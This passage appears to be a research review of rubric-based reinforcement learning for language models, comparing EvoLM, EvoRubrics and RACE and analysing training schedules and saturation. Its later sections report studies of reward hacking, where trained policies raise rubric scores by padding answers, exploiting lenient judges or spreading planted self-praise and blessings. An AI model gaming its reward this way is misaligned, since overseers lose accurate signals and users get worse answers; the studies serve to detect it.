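The policy's average over twelve benchmarks was 69.3, compared with 67.5 for a policy trained on the untrained Qwen3-8B's rubrics. Two of the benchmarks test coding, and separating them from the others changes the picture:

| Source of the reward | All twelve | Two coding tests | Other ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoLM | 69.3 | 77.4 | 67.7 |
| Rubrics from untrained Qwen3-8B | 67.5 | 66.1 | 67.8 |
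| Rubrics from GPT-4.1 | 66.7 | 61.9 | 67.7 |
| Reward model (Skywork) | 59.7 | 57.1 | 60.2 |

On the other ten tests, training the generator made almost no difference on average. On AlpacaEval, the only one of the twelve that tests open-ended answers, EvoLM scored 42.2, below the 45.9 for untrained rubrics. The improvement is therefore in coding, where a program could have supplied the reward.

Even the coding gain varies with the size of the judge. On HumanEval+, the test with the largest improvement, EvoLM scored 86.2 with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, 72.3 with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 85.1 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, a 2026 conference abstract that appears to describe an earlier version of the work, reports an average of 70.0 with a 0.6-billion-parameter judge. The later paper, which uses a different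 reward for the generator, reports an average of 67.9 with the same judge. Differences between versions and settings are thus about as large as the 1.8-point gain over untrained rubrics.

The gain also varied between base models. With OLMo-3-7B, the average was 64.0 with trained rubrics and 63.9 with untrained ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 43.8 and 42.2, but the policy trained with untrained rubrics had collapsed on AlpacaEval, scoring 0.2.

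Li and colleagues also compared their system with earlier ones, using Qwen3-8B as the policy throughout. Training with the frozen Rubric-ARM models gave an average of 67.5, and RLCER gave 66.7, though RLCER trained only on mathematics. Neither exceeded the average with untrained rubrics. A version of EvoLM that trained the generator fully before the policy averaged 68.0 or 68.3, depending on how the pairs were built. Alternating between training the generator and the policy therefore added about a point.

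The trained generator was still useful after it was frozen. New policies based on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 65.2 and 46.9 with its rubrics, compared with 64.4 and 45.7 with GPT-4.1's. These runs come close to measuring U for the finished generator, and the result is positive but small. The Llama policy did better with the frozen generator than in EvoLM's training loop, where it wrote its own rubrics.

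Between the 100th and the 1,000th update, the average criterion in the rubrics grew from 59 to 112 characters, and the share of criteria that contained a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. For a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the final rubric puts 80% of the weight on the answer being 144. A small judge can check for 144 much more reliably than it can check a proof. Li and colleagues attribute such changes to the reward for larger score gaps. Their prompt also encourages them by instructing the generator to give a weight such as 0.8 to a criterion stating the expected answer if the question has a short, checkable one.

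To write such a criterion, the generator has to solve the problem first. If it gets the wrong answer, the rubric will reward responses that make the same mistake, and a policy with the same parameters will probably make it. Using separate models for the two roles raised the generator's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a set of labelled answers, from 46.0% to 48.4%, but the policy's average score stayed at 69.3.

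Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted policy quality poorly. The Skywork reward model reached 86.4% but produced the worst policy in the table. Larger judges applied EvoLM's rubrics much more accurately, reaching 67.6% at 14 billion parameters, but none led to a policy more than about a point better than those from the two smallest judges. When only a correct ranking was rewarded, just 23% of rubrics had a valid format, yet the policy averaged 69.5, slightly above the main result. The policy may not depend much on these details of the rubrics.

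### Scoring rubrics by the revisions they lead to

EvoRubrics, the June 2026 system by Ding and colleagues, also rewards separation, but it adds a reward that measures whether the rubric helps the policy. Policy and generator share a frozen base model, and each has its own LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that training adjusts. For each question, the policy writes four answers, the generator writes four rubrics from the question alone, and the judge scores every answer on every rubric. The result is a table of 16 scores. Here is an invented example with three of the rubrics:

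| | Rubric 1 | Rubric 2 | Rubric 3 | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.53 |
| Answer 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.53 |
| Answer 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.53 |
| Answer 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.53 |
| **Standard deviation** | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 | |

Each answer's reward is the average of its row, which reduces the influence of any one odd rubric. The generator's discrimination reward for each rubric is the standard deviation of that rubric's column. Rubric 3 gets a reward of zero because it gives every answer the same score. Rubrics 1 and 2 get equal rewards, although they rank the answers in opposite orders. Their scores cancel out in the average, so every answer gets the same reward and the policy learns nothing from this question.

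This reward uses the total score, whereas DynamicRubric's uses the verdicts on each criterion. In the first toy case, the standard deviation is 0.47 if all the weight is on one criterion and 0.24 if it is split equally. The generator therefore has an incentive to put all the weight on one criterion, but its reward is the same whether that criterion is the useful one or the harmful one.

Three other rewards, each also weighted 0.25, measure qualities that the standard deviation doesn't. The diversity reward is higher when a rubric's criteria differ more in meaning, measured by the distance between numerical representations of their text. For the alignment reward, the judge rates the rubric's similarity to an expert-written one for the same question, from 0 to 10. The constructiveness reward is the closest of the four to the outer objective.

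To calculate it, the policy revises each of its answers with the generated rubric in its prompt. The judge then scores the original and the revision on the expert rubric:

constructiveness = average of (expert score of the revision − expert score of the original)

Suppose a generated rubric requires a dose of about 150 mEq, and the policy revises answer A accordingly. By the criteria in the first table of the bicarbonate example, A's score rises from 0.29 to 0.71, a gain of 0.43. If the rubric instead requires the full 780 mEq and the policy revises answer B to match, B falls from 0.71 to 0.29. The two rubrics could earn the same discrimination reward, but constructiveness clearly favours the first. (All four rubrics apply to the same original answers, so the originals' scores cancel out in GRPO. In effect, the generator is rewarded for the quality of the revisions.)

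Here the generator's reward depends on how the policy responds to the rubric, and an independent standard measures the result. However, the policy reads the rubric when it revises an answer, so a criterion that states the right dose gives it the answer. In training, the policy receives only the score, and GRPO can reinforce a better answer only if the policy produces one by itself. If none of the four answers has the right dose, a criterion requiring it can be very constructive and still contribute nothing to the policy's update. The discrimination reward partly corrects for this, but a rubric can earn the two rewards through different criteria.

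The method also needs an expert rubric for every training question. Ding and colleagues tested a variant without expert rubrics, and it performed worse. A developer who has expert rubrics could train the policy on them directly, so the main comparison is with a policy trained that way.

| | HealthBench Hard, 4B | HealthBench Hard, 8B | MT-Bench, 4B | MT-Bench, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.5% | 25.9% | 7.82 | 8.04 |
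| After supervised training | 23.8% | 34.3% | 7.50 | 7.96 |
| Then fixed expert rubrics | 27.8% | 38.3% | 6.04 | 7.25 |
| Or EvoRubrics | 36.6% | 42.3% | 7.74 | 7.48 |

The columns show results for Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 difficult cases held out from training. Policies trained on generated rubrics met the physicians' standards better than policies trained directly on physicians' rubrics, by 8.9 points for the smaller model and 3.9 for the larger. On MT-Bench, which rates general conversation from 1 to 10, EvoRubrics lowered the smaller model's score much less than the expert rubrics did, but the larger model still scored about half a point lower than it did with supervised training.

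Ding and colleagues ran an ablation with the 4-billion-parameter model to measure how much of the lead comes from training the generator. They removed each of the four rewards in turn, and then all four, which leaves the generator frozen. The five policies scored between 29.1% and 34.5% on HealthBench Hard. Even the frozen generator therefore beat the fixed expert rubrics, and training it added somewhere between 2 and 8 points. On the medical tests, removing constructiveness or diversity lowered scores the most.

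Ding and colleagues suggest that the frozen generator beat the experts because its rubrics suit a policy built on the same base model. A simpler possible explanation, which they did not test, is that the frozen generator still supplies four rubrics for each question while the expert baseline has one, and averaging the four scores makes the reward less noisy. Training the policy on four fixed rubrics per question would show how much this averaging matters.

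DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge in both training and evaluation, so some of the gain may come from learning what that judge accepts. The fixed-rubric baseline could have gained in the same way, so this affects the size of the scores more than the comparison between them. Each experiment ran only once, which is a more serious limitation. One baseline, in which an outside model adds criteria during training, scored 8.0% with the smaller policy and 37.7% with the larger. This gap suggests that some training runs are unstable, and repeated runs could change the size of EvoRubrics' lead. Training the larger model took 60.5 hours with EvoRubrics, compared with 33.9 with fixed expert rubrics.

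The trained generators did little better than chance at predicting human preferences. On RubricBench, which has 1,147 pairs of answers, a judge using their rubrics chose the preferred answer 51.9% of the time with the smaller model and 52.4% with the larger, compared with 48.9% and 50.0% before training. These pairs cover subjects such as coding and general chat, whereas the generators trained only on medical questions. The generators may still have improved in medicine, but they probably didn't learn a general sense of what people prefer.

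## Saturated rewards and the timing of updates

When a policy trains on a generator's rubrics and the generator trains on the policy's answers, every update to one model changes what the other should learn. Training can cycle, with each model adjusting to the other's last update. It can also stall when the policy satisfies the rubrics and its scores stop varying. Developers can influence both problems by changing how many updates each model gets before training switches to the other.

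### A game with two learners

A simple game shows why the schedule can matter. One player controls x and tries to raise the product xy, while the other controls y and tries to lower it. Each follows the gradient with a step size of 0.1, so x changes by 0.1 × y and y changes by −0.1 × x. The equilibrium is at x = 0 and y = 0, where both updates are zero.

Suppose they start at x = 1 and y = 0. If they move simultaneously, each responds to the other's old position, and every step takes them about 0.5% further from the equilibrium. After 100 steps they are 1.64 times as far away as at the start. If they alternate, the second player responds to the first player's new position. The quantity x² + y² + 0.1xy then stays constant, which keeps their distance from the equilibrium between 0.97 and 1.03. They circle it about once every 63 steps without reaching it.

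*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves both results. It uses the game to illustrate the training of generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes fake images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. People who train GANs mostly alternate the two networks' updates. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) adds that simultaneous steps diverge at any step size, whereas alternating steps stay bounded up to a maximum step size, which is 2 in this game.

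Long turns can undo the benefit of alternating. Taking 50 steps while the opponent stands still has the same effect as taking one step 50 times as long. With steps of 0.1, a turn of more than 20 steps exceeds the step-size limit of 2, and the players spiral outwards much faster than if they moved simultaneously.

Co-evolution resembles this game in that each model learns from the other's past behaviour. A steady reward curve is therefore weak evidence of progress, since players who circle forever also look stable. The outward spiral is probably less of a worry. Fine-tuning uses small steps, and even 1,000 simultaneous steps of 0.01 increase the distance by only 5%. A KL penalty should help too. If each coordinate in the game also moves back towards zero at 0.1 times its value, 100 simultaneous steps of 0.1 reduce the distance to 61% of where it started. (In the game, this pull happens to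 lead to the equilibrium. A KL penalty only pulls a model back towards its starting point.)

The rewards also differ. Ding and colleagues call EvoRubrics adversarial, but its generator earns part of its reward for spreading out the policy's scores and none for lowering them. In EvoLM, unlike in the game, the policy and the generator share all their parameters, so training one directly changes the other.

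### How often each model trains

| System | Schedule |
|---|---|
| EvoRubrics | One update of each model on every batch |
| RLCER | One model, trained in both roles together |
| EvoLM | 50 policy updates, then 50 generator updates |
| DynamicRubric | Rounds: the generator trains first, then the policy |
| RACE | Switches according to the rewards, after roughly 25 policy updates and 12 generator updates |

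In the game's terms, EvoRubrics takes simultaneous steps. The answers, rubrics and rewards all exist before either model is updated, so neither model responds to the other's latest change. Ding and colleagues describe the schedule as alternation within a step because EvoRubrics updates its two adapters one after the other. EvoLM does alternate, but it generates answers ahead of time to keep its hardware busy, so some of them come from a policy up to four updates old.

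Li and colleagues tested EvoLM with phases of different lengths. The policy's average over twelve benchmarks was 67.9 with phases of 2 updates, 68.5 with 10, 68.6 with 20, 69.3 with 50 and 68.7 with 100. They suggest that very short phases leave each model too little time to learn, and that the generator trains on answers from an outdated policy when phases are very long. The pattern is not very robust, since their published results on the eight benchmarks that the RACE paper later used average 71.2 with phases of 2, 71.7 with 10 and 71.3 with 50. Phase length seems to matter little within this range, and nothing in the results looks like the game's outward spiral.

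### Prompts that stop teaching

Chen and colleagues, who built RACE, first re-ran EvoLM's fixed schedule to see how often advantage collapse occurred. At each checkpoint, they took 100 fixed prompts and counted those for which all the sampled answers got the same reward.

| Training step | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with identical rewards | 32% | 27% | 27% | 29% | 44% |
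| Rubrics in a valid format | 70% | 87% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

The policy's average over five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 in the second half of training, between steps 500 and 1,000. Depending on the checkpoint, 16% to 28% of the rubrics had two criteria so similar that meeting one largely meant meeting the other.

These figures are reasonable evidence that a fixed schedule wastes effort, but the jump to 44% is less certain. It appears at a single checkpoint of one run, and the 44% figure, measured on 100 prompts, has a standard error of about five percentage points. The re-run also produced worse rubrics than the original. Li and colleagues reported that 99% of their final rubrics had a valid format and that 0.3% of the criteria were bare labels such as "Flow and Coherence". In the re-run, 82% of the rubrics had a valid format and 12% of the criteria were bare labels. Malformed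 rubrics may have caused some of the identical rewards, but not all of them, because 27% of prompts still had identical rewards at step 600, when nearly every rubric was valid.

EvoLM already has a partial remedy. It keeps sampling until it has 64 prompts whose scores vary, and trains the policy only on those. At a collapse rate of 27%, it must sample about 88 prompts to fill a batch, and at 44% about 114. Collapse therefore increases the computation EvoLM needs but doesn't leave it short of usable prompts.

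### How RACE decides what to train

Identical scores can have two causes. The policy may have written nearly the same answer eight times, in which case equal scores are correct. Or the answers may differ in ways that the rubric doesn't measure. RACE tries to tell these cases apart for each prompt and retrains the generator only on the second kind.

As in EvoLM, a single Qwen3-8B model acts as both policy and generator, and a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model is the judge. For each prompt, the policy writes eight answers and the generator writes one rubric. RACE then checks whether the judge's scores have a standard deviation of at most 0.03, or whether at least 70% of the 28 pairs of answers tie. If neither is true, the policy trains on the prompt as usual.

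If the scores are too similar, RACE compares the answers themselves. It counts how many of their three-token sequences are distinct and uses another model to measure how much they differ in meaning. If both measures are low, it discards the prompt. Otherwise it attributes the similar scores to the rubric, leaves the prompt out of the policy's update and stores it for training the generator.

Leaving out prompts whose answers have nearly equal scores makes sense because GRPO can magnify trivial differences between them. But the 70% rule can also remove useful prompts. If seven answers tie and one is far better, 75% of the pairs tie, so RACE would drop the prompt, even though a rare, excellent answer is the most important kind for GRPO to reinforce.

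The comparison of answers also looks unreliable. The published cut-off for distinct sequences is 5%, but eight identical copies of an answer with no internal repetition would score 12.5%, so RACE would store the prompt as a failure of the rubric. Even if the answers differ, the rubric may not be at fault, because eight correct solutions to a mathematics problem can use different methods and still deserve the same score. The paper does not report how often RACE assigned each label.

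RACE counts a prompt as saturated when its scores are both high and nearly equal. It switches from training the policy to training the generator when a moving average of the share of saturated prompts reaches a threshold, initially 40%. It switches back when the generator's average reward over the last five updates is no more than 0.005 above the average over the previous five. RACE also adjusts both thresholds to keep phases near target lengths of 25 policy updates and 12 generator updates. The average policy phase fell from 27.0 updates in the first half of training to 21.4 in the second. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that rewards saturated sooner as the policy improved.

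### The old rubric as the standard

To train the generator, RACE needs to know which answers its rubrics should favour. It takes this from the scores that the old rubric gave. For each stored prompt, it keeps the answer with the highest score and the one with the lowest, along with the gap between them. The generator then writes eight new rubrics for the prompt, and the judge scores both answers on each. The reward for a rubric is

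new gap ÷ (old gap or 0.05, whichever is larger), limited to between −1 and 1

The new gap is negative if the rubric reverses the order of the two answers.

Suppose an old rubric gave 0.85 to an answer that recommends 780 mEq of bicarbonate and 0.80 to one that recommends the safer 150 mEq. A new rubric that corrects the mistake by giving them 0.3 and 0.9 gets the lowest possible reward, −1, while one that repeats the old scores gets the highest, 1. The generator therefore learns to reproduce the old rubric's mistakes.

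If all eight answers tie under the old rubric, a fixed rule decides which one counts as better. The generator writes its rubrics from the prompt alone, so it can't systematically favour the arbitrary winner. The resulting errors should mostly cancel out over many prompts, though they still add noise to the generator's training. Small score gaps may do more harm, because a bias in the old rubric can produce them in the same direction on thousands of prompts.

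The paper reports that 5.23% of pairs in a retained subsample were near-ties, with an old gap below 0.025. This is hard to reconcile with the roughly one quarter of all prompts that had identical scores during RACE's training, and therefore an old gap of zero. Unless their answers were also nearly identical, RACE should have stored these prompts for the generator, making near-ties very common. The subsample may exclude most near-ties, but the paper does not explain how it was chosen. Discarding near-ties would avoid the noise but also remove the saturated prompts that RACE is meant to repair.

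The limit on the reward creates another difficulty, because the generator gains nothing by widening a gap that was already 0.05 or more. A rubric earns the maximum reward once it separates the pair of answers by the old rubric's gap or by 0.05, whichever is larger. Only 12% of the rewards were at either limit, so nearly nine in ten rubrics separated the answers by less than this threshold. Choosing the highest and lowest of eight scores probably contributed, because extreme scores are partly due to luck and tend to be less extreme under a new rubric.

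### What RACE achieved

Chen and colleagues tested the policies on eight benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, reasoning and factual knowledge. Each policy started from Qwen3-8B and received 500 updates.

| Source of the reward | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| RACE | 73.0 |
| EvoLM | 71.3 |
| Rubrics from prompted GPT-4.1 | 71.0 |
| Frozen Rubric-ARM models | 70.8 |
| Rubrics from prompted Qwen3-8B | 70.1 |
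| RLCER | 68.6 |
| Reward model (Skywork) | 63.5 |

RACE came first with 200 generator updates, compared with EvoLM's 500. But it beat rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote from a prompt, with no generator training, by only 2.0 points, and EvoLM beat them by 0.3. BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and PopQA, a set of factual questions, account for well over half of RACE's lead over EvoLM. All eight benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so they provide little evidence about the open-ended tasks for which developers need rubrics.

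The baseline scores match those in Li and colleagues' paper, which used twelve benchmarks. The RACE comparison omits four of them, including HumanEval+, where EvoLM had its largest lead. Comparing current answers with much older ones, from 100 to 300 updates earlier, raises EvoLM's average on the remaining eight to 72.2, which leaves RACE less than one point ahead.

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of RACE one at a time. They measured the policy's average and the generator's accuracy on RewardBench 2, where EvoLM's generator scored 46.0%.

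| Version | Policy average | Generator accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full RACE | 73.0 | 49.2% |
| Thresholds stay fixed | 72.1 | 47.1% |
| Generator trains on randomly chosen prompts | 71.4 | 47.9% |
| Random phase lengths | 71.4 | 45.3% |
| Fixed phases of 50 updates | 71.3 | 44.3% |
| Only prompts with collapsed advantages removed | 70.9 | 45.1% |
| Policy trains on every prompt | 70.8 | 48.7% |

Changing the timing lowered the generator's accuracy by four to five points, which is the best evidence for the triggers. However, the full system also gave each model shorter phases and trained the generator about half as often as the policy. Chen and colleagues did not test a fixed schedule of 25 policy updates and 12 generator updates, which would show whether the triggers add anything beyond these differences.

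The policy averages are harder to interpret because removing almost any single part brings the average back to about EvoLM's level, as if the remaining parts didn't help without it. The parts may depend on each other, or the full system's score may be partly luck.

A test of RACE's settings makes chance a more plausible explanation for its lead over EvoLM. RACE adjusts its cut-offs for similar scores, aiming to withhold about 20% of prompts from the policy. But it always withholds prompts whose scores are identical, and these made up more than 22% of prompts at every checkpoint shown. By the published formula, the cut-offs would therefore keep tightening until RACE withheld only complete ties, well before the middle of training. With a target of 10%, this would happen sooner, so the two settings should be almost equivalent for most of the run. Yet the policy averaged 71.4 with the lower target,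 1.6 points below the main result. Differences early in training may have had a lasting effect. But if chance explains the gap, it can produce differences nearly as large as RACE's lead over EvoLM.

RACE's rubrics were also more accurate than EvoLM's on JudgeBench, another set of labelled answers, scoring 35.0% against 32.2% with the small judge and 62.2% against 57.9% with GPT-5.4. But Li and colleagues had reported 44.4% for EvoLM with the small judge, well above both of the scores Chen and colleagues got with that judge.

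### The saturation that remains

Advantage collapse persisted in RACE. Over the whole run, 24.5% of prompts had the same score for every response, and the rate was 22.4% near the end. The later rate is about half the 44% in the re-run of EvoLM after the same number of policy updates, although the two figures come from different prompts. The average standard deviation of scores within a prompt also fell from 0.073 to 0.064, so even the prompts that still provided a training signal were becoming less informative overall.

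Nearly all of this collapse happened at the top of the scale. Every answer scored at least 0.8 in 95.5% of the groups with identical scores, and every answer scored 0.2 or less in only 2.2% of them. Rubrics too strict for the policy were evidently not the problem.

At step 50, every answer already scored at least 0.8 on 74% of prompts, and by step 700 the share had risen only to 76%. Chen and colleagues attribute the high scores to the policy improving until it satisfies the rubric, but the rubrics, the judge or both must have been lenient almost from the start. Some prompts may also have been too easy. Every policy in the comparison correctly answered at least 94% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On questions like these, identical high scores may be correct, and a better rubric generator shouldn't change them.

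### Evidence of cycling and forgetting

Rewarding the rubric generator for separating the policy's answers could lead to cycling. DynamicRubric's generator, for example, earns more reward by dropping a criterion that every answer meets and by restoring it if some answers later fail it. While the criterion is gone, the policy isn't rewarded for the skill it tests and may lose that skill.

The published results for EvoLM and RACE don't settle whether this happens. EvoLM's criteria grew longer and more specific fairly steadily, which suggests a gradual change in style, but Li and colleagues' examples show that individual requirements can still disappear. One prompt asks for a 500-word article in three sections, with places for anecdotes, quotes and imagined scenarios. At step 100, the rubric gives 10% of the weight to the word count. By step 1,000, all the weight is on the sections and their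 contents, so a policy could write 2,000 words without losing points.

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a criterion may have disappeared and then returned during training. For the question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, RACE's rubrics at steps 50 and 700 require an explanation of why the best rectangle is a square, but the rubric at step 350 does not. Generators sample their rubrics, so three rubrics for one prompt could differ in this way by chance. A better test, which neither paper reports, would be to score later policies on rubrics from earlier in training, across many prompts, and see whether they still meet the old criteria.

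Repeated runs would show how much of the variation is due to chance. Chen and colleagues ran RACE three times but did not report how much the results varied, and they compared it with baseline scores published by others. The closest thing to a replication of alternating training is the earlier version of EvoLM, *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, which reports an average of 69.5 for alternating between the models and 68.4 to 68.7 for training the generator first. The later paper also reports an advantage of about one point.

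## Policies that satisfy the rubric without improving

A policy's rubric score can rise while its answers get worse, as happened with criterion 2 in the first toy case. This is reward hacking, and it does not require intent.

Scores can rise without improvement because the judge makes mistakes or because the rubric leaves something out. A mistaken judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, as with the vacuous credit that *MetaRubric* measured. An incomplete rubric allows an answer to meet the criteria and still be worse, for example by giving the right dose of bicarbonate only after pages of general advice. A better judge reduces mistaken credit but doesn't fix an incomplete rubric.

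### Mistaken credit

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts, with fixed rubrics from RubricHub, a public collection. They ran the training twice in each domain, once with GPT-4o-mini as judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model that costs more to run.

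A panel of three models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same answers on the same criteria but took no part in training. On the untrained policy's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both domains.

Every 25 updates, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated

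exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject) ÷ (weight of all new credits)

| Domain | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rate can rise even if the policy isn't exploiting the judge more. A judge that scores borderline criteria inconsistently will pass some of them by accident at every checkpoint. If these accidental passes stay at 100 per checkpoint while real improvements fall from 156 to 54, the rate climbs from 39% to 65%.

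With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the medical policy's training reward rose until the end, but its reward based on the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to about 0.38, then fell to 0.36. Its HealthBench score, judged by GPT-4.1, rose from 21.4% to 29.3% after 200 updates, then fell to 27.7% by update 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the policy scored 31.6% at update 450. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters received higher rewards from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

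Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to classify 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of a compound criterion. In 35%, the judge read an unstated claim or reason into the answer, and in 29% it accepted something related but less exact. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. This suggests that some criteria are hard for any judge to apply, so a generator could help by writing criteria with one explicit requirement each.

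The lower rates for GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger training judge, may partly reflect errors by the panel. On a separate set of answers that medical and science experts had labelled, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel's members did. The panel is therefore useful as a second check, but it isn't clearly more accurate than GPT-OSS-120B.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

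Running three large models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalisation gap, which needs only the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten answers, and calculate how likely the policy would have been to write those answers without the rubric:

gap = average of (log probability per token without the rubric − log probability per token with it)

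If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is log(0.4 ÷ 0.5) = −0.22. The gap moves towards zero as the policy's writing without seeing the rubric becomes more like what it would write with it.

Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, the gap stopped closing midway through, while the training reward gave no reason to stop. Across the three sizes of medical policy, stopping at the gap's best point left the panel reward at most 0.13% below its peak, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below when stopping at the highest training reward.

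The gap measures how closely the policy follows the rubric, so it can't show whether the rubric is incomplete. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap was still shrinking at the end of training, even though judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model, as described below.

The same experiment supports the earlier doubt about EvoRubrics' constructiveness reward, which was that a rubric can help a policy much more when the policy reads it than when it is used to score the policy's answers in training. The untrained medical policy scored 0.75 with the panel when it had the rubric in its prompt. Without the rubric in its prompt, it never scored above about 0.38, even after training with GPT-4o-mini as judge.

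### Planting a bias

In an ordinary run, no one knows exactly when hacking began or which of the judge's weaknesses caused it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by adding a known bias to the reward. Their test system, CHERRL, uses

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The features are certain words, a blessing, praise of the answer itself, and a particular layout. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a bonus for one feature at a time on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. For each of 12 pairs of thresholds, they found the first update at which both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature passed their thresholds. They took the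 most common of these updates as the onset of hacking.

Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs:

| Dataset | Feature | Onset (update) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

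The odds ratio comes from the first 60 updates, before any hacking. It is above 1 if the feature was more common in answers with good rubric scores than in the rest. Within each dataset, features with higher ratios started to spread sooner. This fits with GRPO, which reinforces every token in a high-scoring answer, including any blessing it happens to contain. But there are only three features per dataset, and how common each one was at the start could also matter. Wang and colleagues suggest rarity as the reason the other two runs showed no hacking.

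The layout bias was the only feature that did not spread quickly after the onset. When prompted directly, the untrained policy produced the required layout only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

The self-praise bias hurt HealthBench scores the most. The policy trained with it scored 36.1%, compared with 42.8% before training and 47.4% after training without a bias. Policies trained with the other two biases scored 43.2% and 44.4%, so they still improved slightly, but much less than without a bias. A bonus worth half of a perfect score is probably larger than most natural biases, so hacking caused by natural biases may take longer to appear. The link between odds ratio and the onset of hacking held for bonuses from 0.3 to 1.0.

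Wang and colleagues then had a language-model agent look for the onset of hacking in the training logs, which contained the prompts, rubrics, answers and total rewards but not the separate bonus. The agent compared early answers with late ones, guessed what the shortcut was and narrowed down when it spread. The best version came within 16 updates of the reference onset in five runs and was 82 updates late in the sixth, where the layout bias spread gradually. General coding agents were less accurate, and monitors that examined one training step at a time missed three of the six cases. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

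### When the criteria are met

To look for incomplete rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained medical policy with the one trained using GPT-OSS-120B on 500 prompts. The panel judged each pair of answers with the rubric and again without it. On the 432 prompts where both comparisons had a clear majority, the panel preferred the trained policy 86% of the time with the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy 82% of the time without it.

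The panel's ratings from 1 to 7, given without the rubric, show what changed:

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to the rubrics, which put 90% of their weight on criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% on criteria that require an answer to be correct or to leave something out. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it could go wrong. Training raised the share of presence criteria that answers met from 28% to 43%, while the share of the other criteria they met slipped from 52% to 50%.

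As the policy met more presence criteria for a given prompt, its answers tended to contain more false claims, mainly because they were longer and contained more claims overall. The share of claims that were false hardly changed, but more false claims are still worse for a patient.

The prompt for the judges who worked without the rubric warned them about padding and told them to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This is sensible guidance for medical advice, but it probably widened the gap. On HealthBench prompts, the preference for the untrained policy was much smaller, at 57% of clear cases. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once.

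### Making criteria hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) starts from the same reversal and attributes much of it to the weighted sum, which lets an answer that misses the one decision that matters make up the lost points with easy extras.

The paper measures the coverage and appropriateness of medical answers. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score, and appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as stating an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored both, while another model, Doubao-mini, supplied the training reward. Given only the prompt "My baby has a fever", the policy trained on a weighted sum replied with 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

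In ProRubric, the paper's method, a language model sorts the criteria for each prompt into two to five groups before training. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. The model also rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a condition that voids the credit, such as delaying urgent care.

Suppose the bicarbonate rubric puts the formula, the 150 mEq dose and avoiding the fault in one group, with a total weight of 11, and the explanation in a second group with a weight of 4. The score for Answer A, which recommends the dangerous dose, falls from 0.29 to 0, so it no longer earns anything for correct multiplication. Answer B scores 11/15, or 0.73. But this only works if the criteria are grouped correctly. If the formula had its own group and the other three criteria formed the second, A and B would both score 0.33, and the policy would earn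 no extra reward for the safer answer.

These are the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three training runs:

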